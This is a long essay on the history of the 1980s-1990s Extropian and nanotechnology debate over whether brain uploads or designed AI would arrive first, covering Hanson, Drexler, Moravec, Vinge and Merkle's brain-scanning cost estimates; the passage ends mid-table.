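# Uploads or designed AI first? The debate among Extropians and nanotechnology enthusiasts

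## The two routes and the people who argued about them

Between the mid-1980s and about 2000, a small circle of nanotechnology enthusiasts, roboticists, cryonicists and self-described Extropians argued about whether uploads or designed AI would come first. An *upload* is a mind that runs on a computer from a model of one particular person's brain. Later writers also call it a "whole brain emulation" or "em". *Designed AI* is a machine mind that people program, evolve or train without copying a particular brain. It is usually just called AI, but "designed" distinguishes it from uploads, which are also artificial.

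The order seemed to matter because many of these people expected either kind of mind to surpass ordinary human ability fairly soon after it appeared, which would give the earliest ones a lot of influence over what happened next. An upload would start with the motives of the person it came from, while a designed AI would start with only those its makers remembered to include. How strongly this favors uploads depends on how far one trusts a human being with that much power.

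### What each route needs

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the most careful definition of an upload from the period. Robin Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on. He described uploading as a way around this difficulty. Researchers pick out small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and learn how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. Then they take a real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the computer should respond to inputs much as the original brain did.

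Hanson compared uploading to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. Designing an AI is more like rewriting the program from scratch. The comparison also explains why an upload would keep the original person's motives, because its makers wouldn't know enough to change them.

So uploading needs:

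- A scan that captures the units, their states and their connections. Hanson's version is a *destructive scan*, because it takes the brain apart to read it.
- A good model of each kind of unit. Near misses could be nasty. Hanson expected brain models that got details like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong to go crazy or attempt suicide.
- Enough computing power to run all the units together, and at least crude senses and fingers so that the upload has some contact with the world.

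Designed AI also needs computing power, but it doesn't need the brain scan or the neuron models. Its designers must either understand intelligence well enough to build it or use a training or evolutionary process that can find what they don't understand.

Nobody knew how much computing power either route would need. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes a workshop on the subject that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most thought parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case computers might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. That would be a bigger problem for uploads than for designed AI, because an upload has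 to reproduce what the neurons do, while a designer can look for a way to get the same result with less computing.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worried more about software than hardware. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he expected a personal computer to be powerful enough to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. Neither route to the software had impressed him so far. Imitating nervous systems was very slow, partly because examining working brains is so tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change that. Conventional AI had imitated some rational thought, which he estimated was about a millionth of the problem.

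### What nanotechnology would change

Some of the others were counting on new instruments. K. Eric Drexler was the main advocate of *molecular nanotechnology*, which is manufacturing by machines that place molecules precisely. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a later edition of his popular 1986 book, starts from the fact that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as ribosomes, which build proteins by following instructions in strands of RNA. Drexler expected engineers to design protein machines and then use them to build tougher machines out of materials such as ceramic or diamond. This work would eventually lead to the *assembler*, a programmable device that adds a few atoms at a time to a workpiece and can make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. He thought these developments would spread worldwide within ten to fifty years.

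Two devices related to the assembler bear directly on whether uploads or designed AI would come first. One is the *disassembler*, which takes an object apart a few atoms at a time and records what it removes, layer by layer. Drexler introduced it as a general tool for analysing objects, but used on a preserved brain it would be a destructive scanner with about as fine a resolution as anyone could want.

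A *nanocomputer* is a computer with molecular parts. Drexler calculated that even a purely mechanical one, with moving parts instead of electrical switches, could hold a billion bytes in a box the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to go, so they would arrive in about a tenth of the time. He thought electronic nanocomputers would probably run thousands of times faster than the microcomputers of the day.

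Nanotechnology seems to favour uploads, because it would give uploaders both the scanner and the hardware, but AI designers only the hardware. However, a disassembler records only where the atoms are, and somebody still has to work out what those atoms do in a synapse. Abundant computing power would also change what an AI designer has to understand, because methods that are hopeless on a slow machine, such as evolving a mind by trial and error, look possible on a fast enough one.

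Drexler's arguments were also much stronger on whether assemblers could be built than on when. He argued that existing molecular machines already perform the basic functions and that engineers can combine parts with those functions into bigger machines. If he was right, assemblers are possible, but this gives very little indication of how many decades they will take. Any date for the first upload that depended on assemblers was therefore uncertain too. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* reports that later analysis by Drexler and others found swarms of microscopic assemblers to be far from the most efficient way to build things, and that he changed his design to a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven.

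### The venues

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year his book came out, to promote the book's ideas. The institute held its first research conference, which was invitation-only, in Palo Alto in October 1989. In 1992 it added a general conference for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. Nanotechnology also had a newsgroup, sci.nanotech, on Usenet, the public discussion system of the early internet. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* credits Hall with founding the group and moderating it for a decade. The group was running by December 1990, when it carried a reprint of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990).

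The Extropians had wider interests. Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, described Extropians as people who use technology to overcome "genetic, biological, psychological, cultural, and neurological limits". They also tended to like free markets and dislike governments, and the magazine ran articles on privately produced law and electronic cash alongside others on nanocomputers. Reboil's *Extropy* indexes 17 issues, the last from 1996. *The Extropian Creed* puts the number of subscribers at several thousand before the magazine moved to the Web in 1997.

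Uploading was an early and frequent topic. The second issue carried a review of Moravec's book *Mind Children*. David Justin Ross wrote about uploading consciousness in issue 9, Moravec contributed "Pigs in Cyberspace" to issue 10, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who had worked out what scanning a brain would take, wrote "Uploading Consciousness" for issue 11. Hanson's article followed in issue 13. The bibliography in Filiss's *Uploading* dates these four articles from 1992 to 1994.

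More and Tom Bell, who wrote for the magazine from its early issues, also set up the Extropy Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* dates this to 1990, though the magazine didn't report the launch until issue 9. Some of the circle met in person at the institute's conferences. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994) comes from the proceedings of the first conference, held that year. Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor and AI pioneer, gave the keynote at the second, in June 1995.

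Most of the arguing happened on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its members over the years included Drexler, Hanson, Minsky, the cryptographer Hal Finney, Nick Szabo, Wei Dai, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to a roll quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The guide counts about 130,000 surviving messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Traffic was uneven. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, Wilson (1994) relayed figures showing 24 messages from 21 people in one slow stretch of that spring, and joked that the list had quieted down since another member left.

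The same people were active in several of these places. Hall, who ran sci.nanotech, wrote six articles for *Extropy*. In May 1998, More announced in *Extropians list to become two lists* that the list was splitting, and added that he was leaving that morning for a Foresight meeting.

### Why cryonicists cared

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It depends on a future technology that can deal with a badly damaged brain, and Drexler's machines were the most detailed proposal for one. The Foresight Institute still cites the medicine it expects from nanotechnology as a reason to preserve people who are dying now.

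This gave cryonicists a personal interest in brain scanning. A healthy person has good reason to refuse a scan that destroys the brain, but a frozen patient's brain has already stopped working, and a good enough record of its structure might make revival possible, either as a plan for repairs or as the basis for an upload. Hanson thought many of the first uploads might well be cryonics patients, if legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains was easier to get. In another footnote he suggested that patients might want to give that permission explicitly. Patients would also be unable to protect themselves while they waited. If a designed AI arrived first and went badly, there might be nobody left to revive them.

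Some of the same people were active in both Extropian and cryonics circles. The Observer (1995) reported in a profile that More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company, and he was running it by the time *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) came out. Part two of Merkle's "The Molecular Repair of the Brain" appeared in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994). That issue was late, partly because five Alcor people had to leave the first Extropian conference early to help with a cryonic suspension.

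### Vinge's list and the third option

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the circle its usual word for what lay on the far side of all this. His *singularity* is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed four ways it might happen:

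- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge's alternative to AI was *intelligence amplification*, or IA, which means raising human intelligence with drugs, surgery, implants or computer aids. He didn't include uploading. He thought IA was very likely the easier route, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. His examples were often modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one human and one computer, and he pointed out that a brain link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus.

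An upload fits awkwardly into this scheme. It begins with a human mind, like IA, and ends up as software, like AI, and some members of the Extropians list did count it as IA. It is easier to place using Vinge's distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live a thousand years without one human insight. An upload on fast hardware would be superhuman only in the weak sense, at least until somebody learned how to improve it, whereas a designed AI need not start with a mind of human quality.

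Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unconvinced. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that people have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This worry applies to uploads at least as much as to people with implants. It is weaker as an argument for designed AI, because a mind without our aggression wouldn't necessarily have our kindness, and Vinge claimed only that such a creature might be better.

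### What survives of the argument

The public archives of the Extropians list begin in about 1996. Subscribers had agreed to keep the earlier posts private, and getting permission from all of them now would be nearly impossible. A few scraps survive because someone copied them elsewhere. For example, Wilson forwarded the 1994 statistics to a list for cryptography enthusiasts. Some early posts to sci.nanotech also exist in Usenet archives.

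This makes the record lopsided. Readers can follow the disputes of the late 1990s message by message, including the bad arguments, but the earlier years survive mainly in finished articles and their acknowledgments. Hanson thanked Finney, Hall, Moravec, More, Szabo and Vinge, among others, for comments on his drafts. He also credited earlier discussions, many of them on the list, with others including Merkle, Keith Henson, Tim May and Mark Miller. He didn't record who had said what, so it is risky to credit any idea in the early articles to the person who published it. Even members had trouble finding out about the early history. Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the list where he could find any account of the two institutes' early days, including who founded them and how they were funded.

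## 1986 to 1993: Drexler and Moravec on machines that overtake people

Drexler and Moravec both thought that machines would probably overtake people within a few decades. Drexler was mainly interested in what such machines could build, and he discussed the brain to show how fast they might think. Moravec, who ran a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how people could keep up with them. His answer was uploading, which he called "transmigration" or "downloading".

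### Drexler on technical AI and fast brains

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divided AI into *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world, and *social AI*, which deals with human minds. Research on technical AI leads toward automated engineering and science. Research on social AI leads toward machines that can pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge can't tell them from people. Drexler expected technical AI to have more effect on the race toward nanotechnology. He also thought it might be easier to build, because a machine that passes for human needs knowledge and intelligence of its own and must also imitate a human's.

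One of Drexler's examples was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat gave it the rules of a futuristic naval war game and a program that simulated battles. Eurisko ran at night, designing fleets, testing them against each other and drawing lessons from the results, and in the mornings Lenat weeded out the designs. Their odd-looking fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the work. A war game with complete written rules is much easier for a program than real engineering, but Eurisko illustrates the kind of machine Drexler had in mind, a useful designer with no trace of a human personality and so very different from an upload.

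Drexler also described a way to build a thinking machine even if nobody worked out how thinking works. Researchers with molecular instruments could learn how synapses and other parts of a brain behave and how they connect. Engineers could then build faster parts that do the same jobs and wire them together in the same pattern. This is close to Hanson's later comparison with porting software, except that Drexler wanted a fast engineer and had no interest in preserving anybody. It's not obvious whether his device counts as an upload or a designed AI. If engineers copied only the general plan of a brain, they would presumably get something like a newborn that still needed teaching. If they also copied the connections that hold an adult's knowledge, they would have uploaded that adult.

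His estimate of the device's speed goes like this:

- Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Electronic switches beat synapses by an even larger factor, so the signals set the limit. A brain-like electronic device should therefore think about a million times faster than a brain.
- The parts would also be smaller. Drexler thought the whole structure would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain takes up roughly 1,400 cubic centimetres, so the distances would shrink about elevenfold, and the speed advantage would rise to more than ten million.
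- Heat might force the device to run slower. For a conservative design he went back to a factor of a million and assumed a million times the brain's power use, or about fifteen megawatts. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, with a high-pressure water pipe bolted to the top.

In ten seconds, this machine could do as much thinking as a person does in ten million seconds, or nearly 2,800 hours. That is about a year of eight-hour working days, so in an hour the machine could do several centuries of design work.

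Drexler admitted that the comparison was crude. A synapse is more complicated than a switch because it changes its own structure as the brain learns. He proposed giving each artificial synapse its own nanocomputer and molecular machinery to rebuild the switch when needed. That might work, but the estimate then depends on assemblers and on good models of how synapses change. The estimate also assumes that engineers are slowed mainly by thinking, not by waiting for test results. Drexler tried to address this with a design that would connect the machine to simulators and to assemblers, which would build its designs for final testing.

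None of this favours designed AI over uploads, since either could run on the same hardware. But it makes being first matter more, because at a millionfold speedup a lead of one day would equal about 2,700 years of thinking. In a later chapter, Drexler warned that machines were evolving faster than people, and that people would have to learn to live with them safely if they wanted a long future.

### The robot surgeon

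*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) described a way for people to join the machines. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) made a revised version of the procedure famous, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapted it for an article. The patient's skull is numbed, but the patient stays awake throughout, with a robot brain surgeon and an empty computer nearby.

1. **Scan.** The surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. Magnetic resonance measurements build up a chemical map of the first few millimetres, while tiny antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons.
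2. **Simulate.** The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on the computer, feeding it the same inputs that the real tissue is receiving. It adjusts the program until the outputs almost match.
3. **Compare.** The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the nearby neurons and send the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference.
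4. **Remove.** Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it out and sucks it away.
5. **Repeat.** The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon withdraws its hand, the body dies, and the simulation wakes up in a new robot body.

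In the 1986 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, or about a billion clumps, so at one clump per second the operation would take more than thirty years unless the surgeon could work on many at once.

The procedure is slow in order to reassure the patient. Moravec knew that many people would say the original had died on the operating table and the copy was a new person. He called this view "body identity" and answered it with "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever they run on. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. On this view the surgeon could also scan the whole brain at once and build the copy afterwards, and Moravec offered that version too. His argument for survival therefore doesn't depend on the gradual procedure, which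 is more of a concession to people who don't accept the argument.

The button is also a weaker test than it looks. If the simulated layer sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will carry on as before, and the patient will report no difference even if part of their experience is missing. A few presses would miss slow faults, such as simulated tissue that can't store new memories properly. The patient might discover those months later, when there is no original tissue to switch back to.

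The gentler alternatives that Moravec suggested differ a lot in how much of the brain they copy:

- A computer worn like a pair of glasses could watch its owner for years, learn to predict every response and take over in a robot body when the owner died.
- A computer could tap the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had cut this bundle to treat epilepsy, with surprisingly few side effects. The computer would listen to the traffic, learn to imitate it and begin to insert messages of its own, then take over lost functions as the brain aged.
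- Moravec borrowed another method from Vinge's novel *True Names*. An old woman with advancing senility writes computer routines to replace her abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies.

The glasses are hard to count as uploading, because the computer learns from behaviour, and perhaps brainwaves, without examining the brain's structure. Moravec expected it to fool the owner's friends on the telephone, but it could do that and still leave out most of what the owner never expressed in words or actions.

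Moravec's surgeon became the standard picture of uploading, with small changes in later versions. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, gave the surgeon a manipulator that branches into billions of nanometre-scale fingers, which peel cells away and wire the remaining tissue to the simulation. He liked the idea but wrote that "the complications here boggle the mind."

### From the retina to the whole brain

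Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level machine begins with the retina. Researchers understood it better than any other large part of the human nervous system, and programmers had spent twenty years getting computers to do similar work on television images. In *After Life* he reasoned as follows:

- The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells. Each one reports on a particular feature of a small patch of the image, such as a spot, a line or some movement, about ten times a second. That makes ten million results per second.
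- A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second, roughly the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.
- To scale up to the whole brain, Moravec could have multiplied by 1,000, going by the number of neurons, or by 100,000, going by volume. The two differ because retinal neurons are unusually small. He settled on 10,000 as a compromise. Multiplying by a billion gives ten trillion instructions per second.

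Moravec's compromise is the weakest step. Scaling by neuron count would give one trillion instructions per second, and scaling by volume would give 100 trillion. He simply picked 10 trillion, which is ten times the first figure and a tenth of the second.

To turn this into a date, he used the price of computing, which had fallen about a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. A typical desk computer was about a million times too slow, which is a thousand times a thousand, so a personal computer would reach human equivalence in forty years. He expected a supercomputer to get there in "a little over twenty years". That looks slightly optimistic by his own rule, since the Cray 2 was 10,000 times too slow and a ten-thousandfold improvement takes nearly twenty-seven years.

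Under the same rule, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Moravec's later figures varied by roughly that factor. *The Age of Robots*, his 1993 conference paper, repeated the brain estimate of ten trillion but gave his human-class robots only three trillion. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) raised the robots' figure to thirty trillion. Both texts put these robots between 2030 and 2040. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) dropped the compromise, scaled by volume and arrived at 100 trillion. According to his later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, new data also showed that computing costs were falling faster than before, so a $1,000 machine would still reach that figure by about 2030.

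The forecast is much more sensitive to the growth rate. If prices had fallen half as fast, the forty years would have become eighty.

Moravec had earlier been more optimistic. His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) called the plan implausible because it required spending billions of dollars on hardware for what might be one humanlike machine. In updates of the article, he predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years, and in *Mind Children* he predicted it in $10,000 personal computers in forty. The dates therefore slipped less than they seem to have, since each prediction was for a cheaper machine.

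Moravec based his ten trillion figure on the instructions that a well-written program needs to do the retina's job. Such a program can ignore how the retina does it, but an upload has to reproduce how the brain works, so running one could take far more computation. Merkle's estimates, which came out soon afterwards, started from the brain's own operations. Moravec did allow for some shortcuts in uploading. In the 1986 scenario, the surgeon sometimes merges several clumps into one more efficient program, but someone has to understand the clumps well enough to merge them. If Moravec's number was about right, it mainly favored people building machines from scratch.

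### Why Moravec expected robots first

Hardware was the easier half of the problem. For the software, Moravec repeatedly compared artificial nerve nets, conventional AI programs and robotics. In 1989 he thought that nerve nets were at their best on simple learning tasks that slugs can manage. Conventional AI programs could match trained people at chess or medical diagnosis, but they had no common sense, and a diagnosis program given the symptoms of a broken car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. He allowed that either approach could eventually solve the whole problem, but he was betting on robotics to do it first.

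Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, gave the reasons in more detail. Early AI programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen. When researchers connected such programs to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine its roboticists could have built to move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec attributed this difference to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, but perhaps less than 100,000 years of abstract reasoning, so he argued that reasoning seems hard only because we're bad at it.

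This is the background to his claim that conventional AI had dealt with only a millionth of the problem. He didn't derive the figure, but in the same article he rated average computers as about equal to people in narrow areas of reasoning and a million times worse at perception and movement. The millionth seems to describe the same gap and shouldn't be taken for a measurement.

Robotics would repeat the evolution of animal minds, one ability at a time, with an occasional look at real nervous systems for hints. Moravec laid out four generations of robot, each lasting about a decade:

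- From 2000 to 2010, robots have the brain power of a reptile and follow fixed programs. If one keeps banging its elbow while it chops beef in your kitchen, you have to find it another place to work or complain to the software company.
- From 2010 to 2020, robots learn from success and trouble. After enough bangs this one starts to use its other hand.
- From 2020 to 2030, robots simulate their surroundings and practise in the simulation, so most of the banging happens there.
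- From 2030 to 2040, the simulator joins up with the reasoning programs that conventional AI has been improving in the meantime. The resulting machine has most human abilities.

After that, robots design their own successors.

Uploading isn't on this list. It differs somewhat from the nerve nets that Moravec ranked as slow, which imitated nervous systems in general rather than a particular person's. But he blamed their slow progress partly on the tedium of examining working brains, which is an even bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to copy a whole brain.

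The robot surgery also implies that designed AI would come before uploads. A robot that can read the signals among living neurons, write an accurate model of them during the operation, and discuss the results is already a very capable designed AI. The operation depends on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" as well, which is much more than Hanson would require in 1994.

In the 1986 essay, Moravec offered uploading as his way out of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people at everything. In 1989 he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He also rejected other ways to keep up. A genetically engineered superhuman would still be made of protein and slow neurons, which made it "just a second-rate kind of robot". A human brain transplanted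 into a robot body would still have the same fixed intelligence.

Moravec, the most famous advocate of uploading, expected designed machines to come first, though perhaps not by much. Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, recalled that *Mind Children* had put mind transfer within about fifty years, or around 2038. That is near the end of the decade Moravec later gave for human-class robots. The dates are too imprecise to show which would come first, but in his scenario machines have to be very good before they can operate on us.

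### Robots as heirs, and what happens to uploads

Moravec didn't think being overtaken would be a disaster. *The Universal Robot* describes intelligent machines as "the children of our minds", which learn our skills, share our goals and take their shape from our values. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote cheerfully of a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

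Moravec's argument depends heavily on the comparison with children, but he did little to support it. Children inherit their parents' emotions through their genes before anyone teaches them anything, while a robot has only what its builders put in or its training produces. Moravec's robots would get their likes and dislikes from programs that respond to success and trouble, but somebody has to choose those programs. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, noticed that Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks as names for two kinds of software message, then drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots and people felt the same things. Leithauser thought the book passed too quickly over whether machines can duplicate everything in a human mind.

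Moravec didn't expect an upload to keep the human personality it starts with, though that personality might make it look like a safer successor than a designed AI. In his account, once the surgeon has finished, the patient finds a speed control and turns it up a thousandfold (ten thousandfold in the 1991 version). Ordinary life now seems unbearably slow, so the patient edits out some of the capacity for boredom. This allows much longer trains of thought, which need more memory. Moravec wrote "That's life" about the complaint he imagined the patient's old friends would soon make, that they were talking to something more like a machine than the person they knew.

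These changes are voluntary, but Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, made them a condition of survival. He imagined a future in which intelligent machines have converted most of the inhabited universe into computers. Uploads live there alongside AIs that grew out of programs for chess, physics, engineering or business, and both have to earn the memory and computing time they run on.

Moravec assumed that an uploaded mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, because people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that a human mind would fit in less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that the body and surroundings would take a thousand times more. A chess program needs neither, and information about what the pieces look like wouldn't improve its play. Moravec thought that a human among artificial minds of this kind would resemble someone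 plodding along in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

To save money, an upload could start by replacing its simulated body, and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that produces only the details it notices. It would still see colours and faces, but much less would be simulated to produce them. It would still be less efficient than the AIs, so it might go on to buy better thinking procedures from them and gradually replace its own. Moravec expected the result to be wonderfully clear-headed and in no sense human, though he allowed that a few uploads might find a niche making human-flavoured art.

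The thousandfold overhead is probably too high. Moravec calculated the storage for a city of a million people by multiplying the figure for one person by a million, without allowing for the surroundings that neighbours share. Uploads who lived together could share most of the computing resources needed to simulate their surroundings. That would slow the process but not stop it, because the AIs would still need no simulated surroundings.

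Moravec's argument depends more on whether uploads have to compete. An upload with enough savings, or with laws to protect its income, could keep its body as a luxury. Its share of the universe might shrink, but plenty of people would accept that. The argument also assumes that compatible mental parts are available. If uploads arrived first, as copies that nobody understood well enough to edit, there would be no AIs to sell them better parts. This is one way the order could matter on Moravec's assumptions, though perhaps only temporarily. Hanson argued in 1994 that selection could be severe even among unedited uploads.

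Moravec doubted that the order mattered in the long run. He concluded in the 1986 essay that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or in partnership with transcribed humans. He thought that anything must keep adapting to its competitors to survive, and that after enough adaptation the descendants of the machines and the humans would be indistinguishable, "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves."

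"Pigs in Cyberspace" undercuts the hope that uploading would keep the future human. A perfect scan would preserve a person's values at first, but whether they lasted would depend on what the upload had to do to support itself. Leithauser similarly worried that immortality might change people so much that the species would in effect be extinct on the day it was achieved. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", though, the damage comes from competition rather than from immortality itself, so it's avoidable in principle if somebody can restrain the competition.

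A year later, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec described a society that does hold it back, at least on Earth. Robot companies do all the work, and human voters tax them to pay everyone a pension. The companies have the law built into their motives and enjoy obeying it. Anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power has to give up their legal standing as a human, their vote and their pension, and leave the planet with a severance payment.

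Moravec was slightly more hopeful about what would happen to these "ex-humans" than he had been in 1992. They were "likely to remain humanly decent", he wrote, because immortals with long memories would prefer to deal with trustworthy partners. But trustworthiness toward useful partners is only a small part of human decency, and it gives little protection to anyone with nothing to trade. He also suggested that ex-humans might keep their basic principles in a sort of constitution, which they would rarely change even while they redesigned everything else, but he expected the constitutions to evolve by natural selection too. He thought that space would develop faster than Earth, and that humans who waited too long before leaving might routinely be eaten by whatever was already out there. People who stayed on Earth, collected their pensions and never uploaded had the best chance of staying human.

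## 1989 to 1993: Merkle's estimates for scanning and running a brain

Moravec's robot surgeon needed a thorough understanding of the brain before it could copy one, and nobody could say when such a machine would exist. Merkle, who worked at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, started from equipment that laboratories could already buy. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), he estimated that within one to two decades a project could map every nerve cell and synapse in a human brain for less than a billion dollars. The plan required only bigger knives, faster microscopes and cheaper chips. He thought nanotechnology was almost certainly feasible, but deliberately left assemblers and disassemblers out of the plan.

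Mapping a human brain was still far beyond anything researchers had done. They had traced at most a few hundred neurons at a time, mostly by eye, and their greatest success was mapping the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons. A human brain has roughly 300 million times as many.

### From brain to wiring diagram

Tracing the cells requires a stain that makes their membranes visible. Microscopists had chosen their stains to suit the human eye, which handles clutter much better than programs do. Merkle's best example of a stain suited to programs was produced by accident. A researcher in Cyrus Levinthal's laboratory had stained zebrafish nerve tissue, and the stain filled the spaces between the cells but left their insides blank. A biologist would call that a bad stain because it hides all the detail inside the cell, but even a simple program could follow the outlines.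 The laboratory couldn't reproduce the stain, but Merkle suspected that people had been rejecting similar ones all along.

The project would then cut the whole brain into slices one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick. A brain is about 7 centimetres high, so this would produce 70,000 slices, each roughly 14 by 18 centimetres. The largest slices yet made at this thickness measured 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle thought nobody had made larger ones because nobody had wanted them. He suggested that if a big, soft block of tissue bent under the knife, the project could copy a deli meat slicer, which supports the meat on a flat plate right up to the blade.

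People who reconstructed nerve cells usually worked with slices about a tenth as thick, because structures in a thick slice overlap too much for the eye to separate them. Merkle wanted to photograph each slice from about 300 angles and have a computer reconstruct the interior, as a medical CAT scanner does. Four groups had already done this with electron microscopes. To scan a whole brain in three years, the slices would sit on spinning discs while the microscope followed them like the needle on a record player. It would spend 2.4 thousandths of a second on each patch, and its beam would move with the tissue to keep the image from blurring.

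Next, a program has to trace each cell from slice to slice. A long-running project at Columbia University had software that could follow a neuron's outline through several slices, but a person had to watch for mistakes. Nobody had fully automated the job for nerve tissue, though one group had done so for a bed of capillaries, which have much clearer edges.

The final task is to work out what each synapse does. Most synapses in the cerebral cortex look like one of two types, and in every case researchers had checked, Type I synapses excited the next cell and Type II synapses inhibited it. Appearance also gave some clues to strength. In sea snails, a particular synapse looked different after training, and the difference matched a change in its strength. For what appearance couldn't show, Merkle relied on stains that bind to particular molecules. For example, the nerve poison tetrodotoxin binds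 tightly to the sodium channels that allow a stretch of membrane to fire, so a visible version would show which parts of a cell can fire. Many of the stains he needed didn't exist yet, and he wrote that the subject deserved its own paper.

### The cost

Most of the costs depend on the number of *voxels*, the smallest cubes of tissue the microscope has to resolve. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, and Merkle judged that voxels 10 nanometres on a side would be small enough to trace their outlines. A cubic centimetre holds 10¹⁸ of these, so a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres holds about 1.3 × 10²¹.

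Electrons scatter at random, so a clear image needs many of them. Measuring a voxel to one part in 128 takes 128², or about 16,000, electrons, and Merkle tripled this to allow for different angles. The whole brain then needs about 6 × 10²⁵ electrons. Delivering them in three years takes a total beam current of a tenth of an ampere. Good microscopes of the day produced a tenth of a milliampere each, so he planned on a thousand of them.

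The computing cost goes like this:

- Merkle allowed 10,000 operations per voxel, a tenth of them for reconstructing the interior of each slice and the rest for recognising what is in it. That makes 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The fastest specialised chip he could find cost $406 and did 320 million operations a second. Three years is 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations.
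- The project would therefore need about 430 million chips, which cost roughly $170 billion. Merkle doubled this for circuit boards and other parts, which brings it to $340 billion.
- The price of computing was falling at least a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, the bill would be $3.4 billion in 1999 and $34 million in 2009.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing | 70,000 slices at $100 each | $7 million |
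| Microscopes | 1,000 at $500,000 each | $500 million |
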